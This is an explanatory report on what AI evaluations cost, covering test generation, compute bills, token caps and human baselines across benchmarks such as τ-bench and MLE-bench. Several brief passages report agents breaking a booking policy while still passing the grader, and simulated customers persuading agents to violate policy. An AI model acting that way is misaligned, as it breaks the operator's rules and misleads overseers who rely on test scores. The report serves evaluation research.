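# Who Pays for AI Evaluation, and What Different Ways of Generating Tests Cost

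## What an AI test consists of and what has to be paid for

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it can do, how often it fails and in what ways. In the simplest case, a tester gives the system an input and applies a rule to decide whether the output passes. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a system, customers to choose a product, and regulators to judge risk. Testing costs money, and how testers generate their tests greatly affects what they pay for each thing they learn.

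The *system under test* may be a bare model or a product. A product is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so that it can act as an agent. The costs are easiest to see in a single test of a product.

### One test from start to finish

One well-known benchmark (a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule) tests a language model as an airline's customer-service agent. For this benchmark, *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a mock airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. They gave the agent a written policy to follow and thirteen tools, including ones that read the booking database and change it, for example by canceling a reservation. They also wrote 50 tasks for the agent.

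The tester begins by writing a situation. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket because her plans have changed. She booked more than 24 hours ago and bought no insurance, so the policy forbids the cancellation, but she will insist. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reproduces such a conversation, in which the customer appeals to loyalty and good service, then loses her temper as the agent keeps refusing. The written situation includes two things the agent can't see, an instruction for whoever plays the customer and a record of the changes a correct agent would make to the database.

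The hard part is wording the instruction so that only one outcome is correct. If the writer forgets to say how the customer prefers to pay, two correct conversations can end with different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and tightened the wording, repeating until they saw no ambiguity. For the benchmark's other half, a mock online shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and checked the ones that almost always failed.

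Then the tester runs the system. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and exchanges messages with the agent until the customer is done or the agent has taken 30 actions. One complete attempt at one task is called a *rollout*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls it a "trial".

The *grader*, which software engineers call a test oracle, is the person, program or model that decides whether the system passed. Here it is a short program that compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed. The insistent customer's reservation, for example, must still exist at the end. Such a check costs almost nothing, and an agent cannot pass it just by saying that it has done the job. But the check doesn't catch every violation. The airline policy in the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench*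 (2025), requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it updates a booking. An agent that makes the right change without asking breaks the policy but still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own grader. A tester who wants to catch such violations has to pay for a different grader. Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap and brittle. Models used as graders cost more and need calibration against people, and human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

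The last step is to read the logs and find out why agents failed, because some failures come from faults in the test itself. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations from the shop and traced four of them to typos or ambiguities in their own instructions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that 25 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty: nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. To find these faults, they looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, had language models re-grade the logs, and then checked each task by hand. Without the faulty tasks, the share that agents completed five times out of five nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13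 agents.

### Compute, labour and modelling

The costs of a test include compute and labour. *Compute* is the processor time, or the fee per unit of text, for every model involved, not only the system under test. On the shop tasks, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so the customer accounted for more than a third of the total. *Labour* is the time of the people who write situations, grade answers and review failures.

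*Modelling cost* is the cost of building and maintaining the simulator, environment or behavioural model that the tests come from. For the airline, that means the database, the tools, the policy and the simulated customer. Much of this cost is labour too, but it belongs on a separate line because most of it is paid before the first test runs and it hardly grows with the number of tests.

The term has its roots in the testing of physical machines and ordinary software. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) describes the tradeoffs in testing self-driving cars. Engineers can write good tests by hand, but this takes a lot of their time. Random generation increases coverage quickly, but many of the tests are invalid, and many of the valid ones never bring the car near a decision worth checking.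 Generating tests from a model of the car's surroundings produces valid and interesting tests, but someone must first build an accurate model.

Ensuring that simulated customers behave like real ones costs money. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on τ-bench that replaced simulated customers with human ones, kept the agent and the grading the same, and measured how much the two groups' behaviour differed. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. A modelling budget is probably too small if it doesn't cover a comparison with real people.

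An elaborate environment also slows down every run. According to *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), interaction with the environment takes about 41% of evaluation time on τ²-bench, where the environment includes the simulated customer, and almost none on a set of competition mathematics problems, which need no environment.

### The cost formula

The steps and the bills combine into one formula:

**total cost = fixed cost + number of tests × (generation + execution + grading) + failures × investigation**

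or, in symbols,

$$C = F + n\,(g + e + k) + f\,v$$

*F* is the *fixed cost* of setting up the test suite, which is paid once and includes most of the modelling cost. The sum in brackets is the *marginal cost* of one more test: *g* for producing the situation, *e* for running the system on it and *k* for grading the result. *f* is the number of failures and *v* is the cost of investigating one. If every test runs *r* times because the system's behaviour varies, the tester pays to produce the situation once but pays for execution and grading every time, so the bracket becomes *g* + *r*(*e* + *k*).

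The formula closely resembles an earlier one from software engineering. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) gives the direct cost of a testing technique as a setup cost, plus an execution cost that grows with effort, plus a removal cost for each fault the technique is expected to find. An outside evaluator of an AI system usually cannot remove faults, so the formula here replaces removal with investigation. The split of the marginal cost into generating, executing and checking comes from *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), which notes that these three costs vary widely from program to program, largely depending on how far a tester can automate each step.

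Wagner also observed that tests generated from a behaviour model cost considerably more to set up than hand-written ones but substantially less per test. Which approach is cheaper overall depends on how many tests are run. The invented numbers below compare two ways of testing the airline agent. In both, 5% of tests end in failure, so the simulator's tests are no better at finding failures than the hand-written ones.

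| Invented figures | Hand-written tests | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Generation + execution + grading, per test | $40 + $1 + $4 = $45 | $0.50 + $1 + $0.50 = $2 |
| Number of tests | 200 | 2,000 |
| Failures, at $50 each to investigate | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost | $10,500 | $21,000 |
| Distinct failures among them | 5 | 20 |
| Cost per distinct failure | $2,100 | $1,050 |

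The simulator costs twelve times as much to set up but half as much per finding. With only 200 tests, it would be the more expensive method per finding: it would cost $12,900 in total, or $2,580 for each of five findings. The two methods break even at about 256 tests.

When tests are cheap, investigation can cost more than the tests themselves. In the table, investigation takes $5,000 of the simulator's budget, while generating, running and grading all 2,000 tests takes $4,000. Of the 100 investigations, 80 lead to a problem the team already knew about. If someone could recognise those repeats for $5 each, the cost per finding would drop to $870.

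The marginal cost can be very low. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reports that simulating and grading 108 customer conversations cost $0.17, compared with an estimated $540 for one human evaluator. This comparison covers only running costs, and the work of building the simulator belongs in *F*.

The formula omits two costs. It includes the cost of reading failures but not passes, although a pass can be an accident or a trick. It also leaves out the cost of the faults that testing misses. Wagner calculated this separately by multiplying, for each fault, the chance that testing overlooks it, the chance that it causes a failure in use, and the cost of the repair and the damage, then adding up the results. An evaluation that costs little to run can therefore lead to large costs for whoever bears the damage.

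### Estimating a failure rate and discovering failures

"Cost per finding" is the right measure only for someone who wants findings. Frankl and colleagues distinguished two goals of testing. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for defects so that they can be removed. In *operational testing*, the tester runs the software on the mix of inputs it will receive in use and waits for failures, in order to learn how reliable it is. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to language models.

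The methods of choosing tests correspond loosely to these goals. *Random testing* draws tests by chance from the possible inputs, without analysing where failures are likely. When the draw follows the frequencies of real use, which engineers call the operational profile, the share of failed tests estimates the *failure rate*, which is the probability that a test drawn from that distribution fails. *Directed testing* uses information about the system, its environment or earlier results to pick tests, usually ones where the tester suspects a problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that random draws from the operational profile are sometimes better than directed tests at finding bugs.

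The number of failures found is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao illustrates this with a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers the failure rate by 0.2 failures a year, ten times the reduction of 0.02 from removing a hundred of the rare faults.

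The two goals therefore require different spending. To estimate how often the airline agent wrongly cancels or refuses, a team needs good records of what customers actually ask for, many tests in those proportions, and a grader whose errors are small compared with the rate it is measuring. Zhao gives an example of a claim worth paying for: with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations with a support service end in a serious failure. Repeated failures are useful here because they count towards the rate, and the team only needs to confirm that each one is real. A team that wants to discover failures should spend on testing unusual situations and on people to read the results, and any money spent finding the same failure again is wasted. The resulting list of failures will be of little use for estimating how often customers encounter them.

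The 50 airline tasks suit neither goal perfectly. Yao and colleagues wrote them by hand rather than drawing them from real traffic, so an agent's failure rate on them applies only to those tasks. A single score can also hide the failure an airline would most want to know about. Kirgis and colleagues compared two older models with roughly equal scores and found that simulated customers talked one into breaking the policy about four times as often as the other.

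A tester can serve both goals in one campaign by over-sampling the suspicious cases and correcting for it in the statistics, but has to plan for that in advance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance from France's evaluation institute for evaluators with limited means. The institute advises them to settle the purpose first, by asking what decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

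### What carries over from software testing

Most of these ideas come from software-testing research, including the cost model, the two goals, the comparison of random with directed tests, and the observation that grading is often the bottleneck. *On Introducing Automatic Test Case Generation in Practice* (2021) reports that automatically generated tests detect only crashes, uncaught exceptions and hangs unless people specify the right answer, and that cheap graders for whole systems remained an open problem.

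This framework fits AI systems less well in three respects. First, Frankl and colleagues assumed that a program always gives the same result for the same input, so one run is enough for each test. A language model may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt, which succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Second, the older theory assumes a specification that settles which outputs are acceptable, and nobody can write one for much of what an AI system does. Even the airline's rules were incomplete. In a flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better deal than the task's writer had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure. Third, developers replace models within months, and a change of model, instructions or tools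 can invalidate earlier results. A simulator may outlast many models, which is the best argument for a high fixed cost, but the tester has to pay the marginal costs again for each new version.

### The parties

The *developer* builds the system and usually tests it first. It has the best access and an obvious stake in the result. The airline example may involve two developers, the company that trained the model and the firm that built the booking agent around it, and they test different things. A *third-party evaluator* is any organisation other than the developer that tests a model, whoever pays it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says such outside work complements internal assessment and can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that third-party evaluators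 may have conflicts of interest too, when they take money from the companies whose models they test.

An *audit* is narrower than a third-party test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, and verification of the developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor of the airline agent would run tests, but would also want to see how the developer tests the agent and what it does with the failures. The aim is *assurance*, which is justified confidence that the system meets a stated requirement.

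*Government institutes* such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models and develop methods. Nine countries and the European Union work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that third-party evaluators will often be short of resources. A *regulator* can demand evaluations or disclosure, but Dave and colleagues stress that it cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and has to act on published scores, audits and incident reports. *Funders* include governments, investors, companies and philanthropic foundations, whose support Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable.

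These roles overlap, and different parties can pay for different terms of the formula. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to get an evaluation built: a government does it, a government hires contractors, a third party does it on a grant, or the AI company does it. One party can build the tests and another can run them. The company Sierra built τ-bench and released the code, so Kirgis and colleagues could test 13 agents without building their own simulated airline. They still had to run the agents and read the logs, and they learned from the logs that half the airline tasks were faulty.

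## Working out the compute bill

The compute bill is the execution term of the cost formula, *e*, added up over every rollout. Model providers charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. They set one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). If the tests need processors of their own, the tester usually rents them by the hour. The bill is then

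$$B = T \times R \times \sum_{c}\left(i_c\,p_c + o_c\,q_c + h_c\,w_c\right)$$

*T* is the number of tasks and *R* the number of times each configuration attempts each task. A configuration *c* is one model in one scaffold, so three models in two scaffolds make six terms in the sum. For each configuration, *i* and *o* are the average input and output tokens per rollout, *p* and *q* their prices, *h* the hours of rented hardware and *w* the hourly rate. Pricing each configuration separately is safer than multiplying an average token count by an average price, because configurations differ a lot in both.

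The number of input tokens is the hardest part to estimate. At every step, an agent usually sends the model the whole history so far. If each of 30 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 465,000 in all, although the finished conversation is only 30,000 tokens long. With 60 steps, the total is 1.83 million, almost four times as much. Many providers discount text they have recently processed (*caching*), so the cost rises less steeply. A pilot of a few rollouts per configuration will give a better estimate than any rule of thumb.

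Suppose a rollout of the airline agent takes 200,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, and a team runs each of the 50 tasks five times. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices for GPT-5 of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, each rollout costs $0.30 and all 250 cost $75. Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so each rollout costs about $3.38 and all 250 cost about $844. The simulated customer's tokens would add to both totals.

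### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, including the airline tasks. Their 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) added up the leaderboard's records after it had grown and found that 242 runs had cost about $46,000, or $190 each. A run here means one agent attempting every task in one benchmark. Evaluating one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800.

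These averages are of little use for planning because the underlying costs vary so much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the cost of the cheapest and most expensive runs on each benchmark. The last column below shows those figures divided by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.19 to $77 | $0.002 to $0.75 |
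| τ-bench airline | 50 | $0.31 to $180 | $0.006 to $3.60 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $2 to $510 | $0.04 to $11 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $5 to $1,610 | $0.02 to $5.40 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing code) | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | $0.08 to $32 |

The most expensive run on GAIA, a set of research questions, cost $2,829. Some of the leaderboard's cost figures are too high because they omit caching discounts for one coding scaffold.

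The $40,000 covered a single run of most combinations. Kapoor and colleagues say they couldn't afford the repeats needed for confidence intervals. Eight runs of everything would have cost about $320,000.

Their experience also suggests budgeting for mistakes. They spent about $1,000 on airline runs before discovering that the scaffold's worked examples included tasks from the test, and had to throw the results away. They skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Anthropic also capped spending at $5,000 a month by default, even for customers in its highest tier, and larger evaluations needed special approval.

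### When the dearer configuration is no better

On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold and $171 to run GPT-5 in another. The cheaper agent scored two percentage points higher. On GAIA, according to Hugging Face, one agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run was more accurate than the most expensive one.

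A sweep of agent configurations using Exgentic, an open framework for running the same agents on many benchmarks, cost its team $22,000. Hugging Face reports that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 and treats the scaffold as a main cause. The model seems to matter at least as much. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) says the study combined five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, and that among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design.

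The team's results page, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, shows both effects on cost. Among its top five entries, agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 cost between $3.78 and $8.54 per task depending on the scaffold, and succeeded on 62% to 73% of tasks. Replacing Opus with Gemini 3 Pro in the cheapest of these scaffolds cut the cost from $3.78 to $0.66 and left the success rate at 62%. The scaffold changed the cost by a factor of about two, and the model by a factor of almost six. The cost per solved task, calculated by dividing cost by success rate, is $11.70 for the best-scoring agent and $1.06 for the cheapest.

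Failed runs in the Exgentic experiments cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, since some agents run for a long time before giving up. An estimate based on a pilot with only easy tasks will therefore be too low.

### A benchmark that needs GPUs

Some tests need hardware as well as tokens. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) had agents enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In each contest, the agent receives a dataset, trains a predictive model and submits predictions. The grader checks whether the submission would have won a medal against the original human entrants. Each attempt may take 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, the type of processor used to train such models.

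One pass through the benchmark therefore takes 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours, which cost $2,700 at the rental price of $1.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the original experiments, used 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per pass. At $15 and $60 per million, the tokens add about $2,800. The total is roughly $5,500, or $73 per competition. Chan and colleagues repeated their experiments at least three times, which brings the bill to about $16,500 for one model and $100,000 for six.

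A tester may save money by checking whether the agent uses the hardware. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with one GPU, 9.1% with none and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. For that model, a tester could have saved the whole GPU bill without changing the result. Stronger agents do use the hardware. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that won medals in 70.2% of the competitions with up to two GPUs, and estimates that it would have won medals in 63.6% with at most one.

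Longer runs can be an expensive way to raise a score. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. At the same rental price, the GPUs for one pass would cost $11,250 instead of $2,700.

### Why one run is not enough

An agent that passes 60% of tasks in one run may always solve the same 60%, or it may solve every task 60% of the time, and a single run doesn't show which. An airline could restrict the first kind of agent to the requests it handles well, but the second kind would be unreliable for every customer.

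Hugging Face cites a τ-bench result in which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight of eight runs. If every task had had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would have passed all eight runs on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of tasks. If it had been perfectly consistent, the figure would have stayed at 60%. The actual agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

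For other purposes, what matters is whether the system can succeed at all. Someone worried about cyberattacks wants to know whether an attacker with several attempts would get through once. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeded in *c* out of *n* runs on a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

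The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain no success. With two successes in ten runs, pass@1 is 20% but pass@5 is 78%. On MLE-bench, o1-preview's medal rate was 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight.

Repeated runs also show how much of a difference between two scores is noise. Chan and colleagues got 7.6% from three runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and 8.7% from 36 runs of GPT-4o, with a standard error of 0.5 points. These results don't establish which model is better, even though the GPT-4o runs alone were allowed up to 64,800 GPU-hours.

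Repeats can also catch faults that have nothing to do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a provider refuses requests because too many arrive at once, some agents fail silently, and the grader counts the failure as a wrong answer. They also describe a provider that replaced a model with a newer version under the same name, so runs from before and after the change weren't comparable. A tester who spreads the repeats over several days is more likely to notice such a change, but then has to discard some of the runs.

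### The token limit is a budget decision

Every agent test needs a rule for when to stop. This is usually a cap on tokens, steps or time, and an agent that reaches the cap without an answer fails the task. A low cap saves money, but the score then doesn't distinguish tasks the agent can't do from tasks it would have finished under a higher cap.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also reused data from two sets of hacking tasks, capped at 50 and 100 million tokens. When an agent's history grew too long for the model to read, a summary replaced the older part. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a separate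 model ended the attempt if they kept repeating themselves. On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without.

The gains below compare the raised cap with the upper end of what evaluators typically allow, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Typical cap (tokens) | Raised cap | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
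| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. Tokens can still matter in software engineering, where the gains were small but the typical caps were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, starts from a lower baseline and reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the typical cap,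 so a tester could keep that low cap and save money.

On the hacking tasks, a low cap can hide what models are able to do. According to AISI, models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite only after using 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the cap was at least 30 million. This is because longer tasks need more tokens. Using its own hacking tasks and software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, AISI found that doubling the time a task takes a skilled person multiplies the tokens an agent needs by roughly 1.6 to 2. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most important for judging risk.

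Capping tokens also distorts estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80% success. For the strongest models on its hacking tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher cap, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper than under the lower cap.

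A higher token cap can be expensive. AISI's suite has 71 hacking tasks. Five attempts at each, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 17.75 billion tokens per model. If every token were uncached input, that would cost $22,000 at GPT-5's 2025 price and $266,000 at Claude Opus 4.1's. A cap of 2.5 million would reduce those figures to $1,100 and $13,300. Actual bills should be lower, because attempts end when the agent succeeds and caching makes repeated text cheaper.

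### More tokens do not always help

This experiment and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard changed different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues raised the reasoning setting, which let the model think longer before each step (up to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models), and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues kept the reasoning setting high throughout and let the agent take more steps and submit more answers. Most of the leaderboard comparisons also rest on single runs, so some of the drops in accuracy may be noise.

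Part of the gain in the AISI experiments came from letting the agent submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. In the main scores, any correct answer during an attempt earns credit, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The high scores are therefore realistic for tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeded, but less so for a customer-service agent that gets one chance to cancel the right booking.

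A tester can also split the same tokens among several short attempts. At the full cap, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%. On SWE-Bench Pro, short attempts did better only at a total of 23 million tokens or more, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models usually gained least from the split.

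### Choosing and reporting a limit

The right spending limit depends on the decision the test should inform. A firm that will spend at most $2 on each customer conversation should test its agent with a $2 limit per conversation. Someone judging what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs a much higher limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

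For a test of capability, the tester can begin with a pilot at a generous cap that includes some of the longest tasks, and record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. One set of long runs then gives the score at every lower cap as well:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *sᵢ* is the final score of attempt *i*, and *κᵢ* is the number of tokens it had used when it reached that score. The indicator **1** equals one if the attempt reached its final score within *t* tokens and zero otherwise. This shortcut assumes the agent would have worked the same way under a lower cap. An agent told it has few tokens may choose a different strategy, so important results at a low cap should come from runs made at that cap.

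The next step is to see whether the curve is still rising at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the full cap and divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak. An agent that scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million is gaining about ten points per tenfold increase, so 43% is a lower bound on what it can do. All six models were still gaining more than one point on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the hacking suite at 50 million. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would specify how large a budget a test needs before a low score is evidence about the model's ability.

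A report should give the whole curve, together with the cap, the number of attempts, the scaffold, the feedback and the rule for counting success. If it has room for only one number, the score at a fixed cost suits a buyer with a fixed budget, and the cost of reaching a fixed score suits someone comparing models' efficiency.

Other measures compare the agent with a person. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. If an agent improves a piece of software more than an engineer does on any budget up to $2,000, and the engineer does better on larger budgets, the horizon is $2,000. The horizon has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget, but we can still compare what each spends to reach the same score. If the engineer needs $400 and the agent needs $20, the agent costs one-twentieth as much. Such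 comparisons should count all costs on both sides, including any hardware used for experiments.

### Falling prices and longer rollouts

Most of these detailed bills are for models from 2025 or earlier, and prices change quickly. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's o3 was 80% cheaper than at its release.

*ScienceFlow*, from August 2026, gives more recent figures for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, a cheap Chinese model. On the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, model fees averaged between $0.01 and $1.92 per attempt, with a mean of about $0.37. In 2024, o1-preview's fees came to about $37 per competition, and it won far fewer medals. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer agent's advantage, because its figures leave out any fees after the first medal and cover only the easier competitions.

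Cheap tokens don't reduce the cost of hardware. In the most expensive of those 22 competitions, on recognising skin cancer, the agent needed 12 hours and two GPUs to win its first medal. At $1.50 an hour each, the GPUs would cost $36, almost twenty times the model fees.

Whether falling prices make up for longer rollouts depends on what the tester wants to know. After an 80% price cut, the same budget buys five times as many tokens. That is probably enough to lower the bill for a fixed set of tasks with a modest cap. Newer models also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues compared them. But finding the limits of the strongest models takes ever longer runs. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on the hacking tasks is a twentyfold increase, which would take a 95% price cut to offset. AISI mentions a recent model that used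 up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. Even at $1 per million tokens, an attempt that long would cost $1,000.

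## Working out the cost of experts, test environments and grading

When an evaluation compares AI agents with people, labour can cost more than compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' time horizons at a 50% success rate for METR. The models used the equivalent of roughly 50,000 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, which would cost $125,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes. Skilled people also spent 2,529 hours doing the tasks while being timed. METR's advertisement for this work, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, the labour would cost about $253,000 before bonuses, but METR had recently raised the rate, so some of those hours probably cost less.

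### Timing human experts

A *human baseline* records how long people take on a task, or how well they do in a fixed time. Readers need it to interpret an agent's score, because solving 60% of a set of tasks is much more impressive if the tasks take engineers a day than if they take five minutes.

Failed attempts make baselines expensive. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Counting the failures, each success took almost nine hours of paid work, or about $880 at the base rate. If a task takes *h* hours, the hourly rate is *w*, and people succeed with probability *s*, each success costs about *wh*/*s*, assuming failures take as long as successes. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour task that 40% of people finish would cost $10,000 per success.

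METR also pays everyone who succeeds a bonus of $50 for each hour the task takes on average, and the fastest person gets another $100 per hour. Suppose three people each spend eight hours on a task and two succeed. The base pay is $2,400, the success bonuses are $800 and the speed bonus is $800, so the task costs $4,000.

The cost grows with the length of the tasks, and testing stronger models requires longer tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Collecting three successful times for each of the other 26 would cost about $125,000 before bonuses, even if every task took only eight hours and half the attempts succeeded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added tasks that it estimates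 would take people far longer.

Fixing the working time makes the bill more predictable. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, gives people and agents eight hours per attempt and compares their scores. Its human baseline consists of 71 expert attempts, or up to 568 hours, which would cost $56,800 at the advertised base rate. Hugging Face estimates that the GPUs for one agent's pass through all seven tasks cost $140 to $840. The baseline is a one-time cost, though, because METR can reuse it for every new model.

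The way a tester pays people can also distort the result. Kwa and colleagues say their bonuses encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, the contractors' own time horizon was about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

Someone who only wants to know how fast models are improving can manage with fairly thin baselines, but deciding whether a model can do a full day's work requires better ones. ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for failed attempts and uncertain human times. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

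How long a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so "a two-hour task" in such a study means one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

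A tester can also ask people how long the work took instead of timing it. METR did this for a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model make its own estimate. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per one-percent speed-up, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Estimating hours this way costs very little, but METR stresses that the result is very uncertain.

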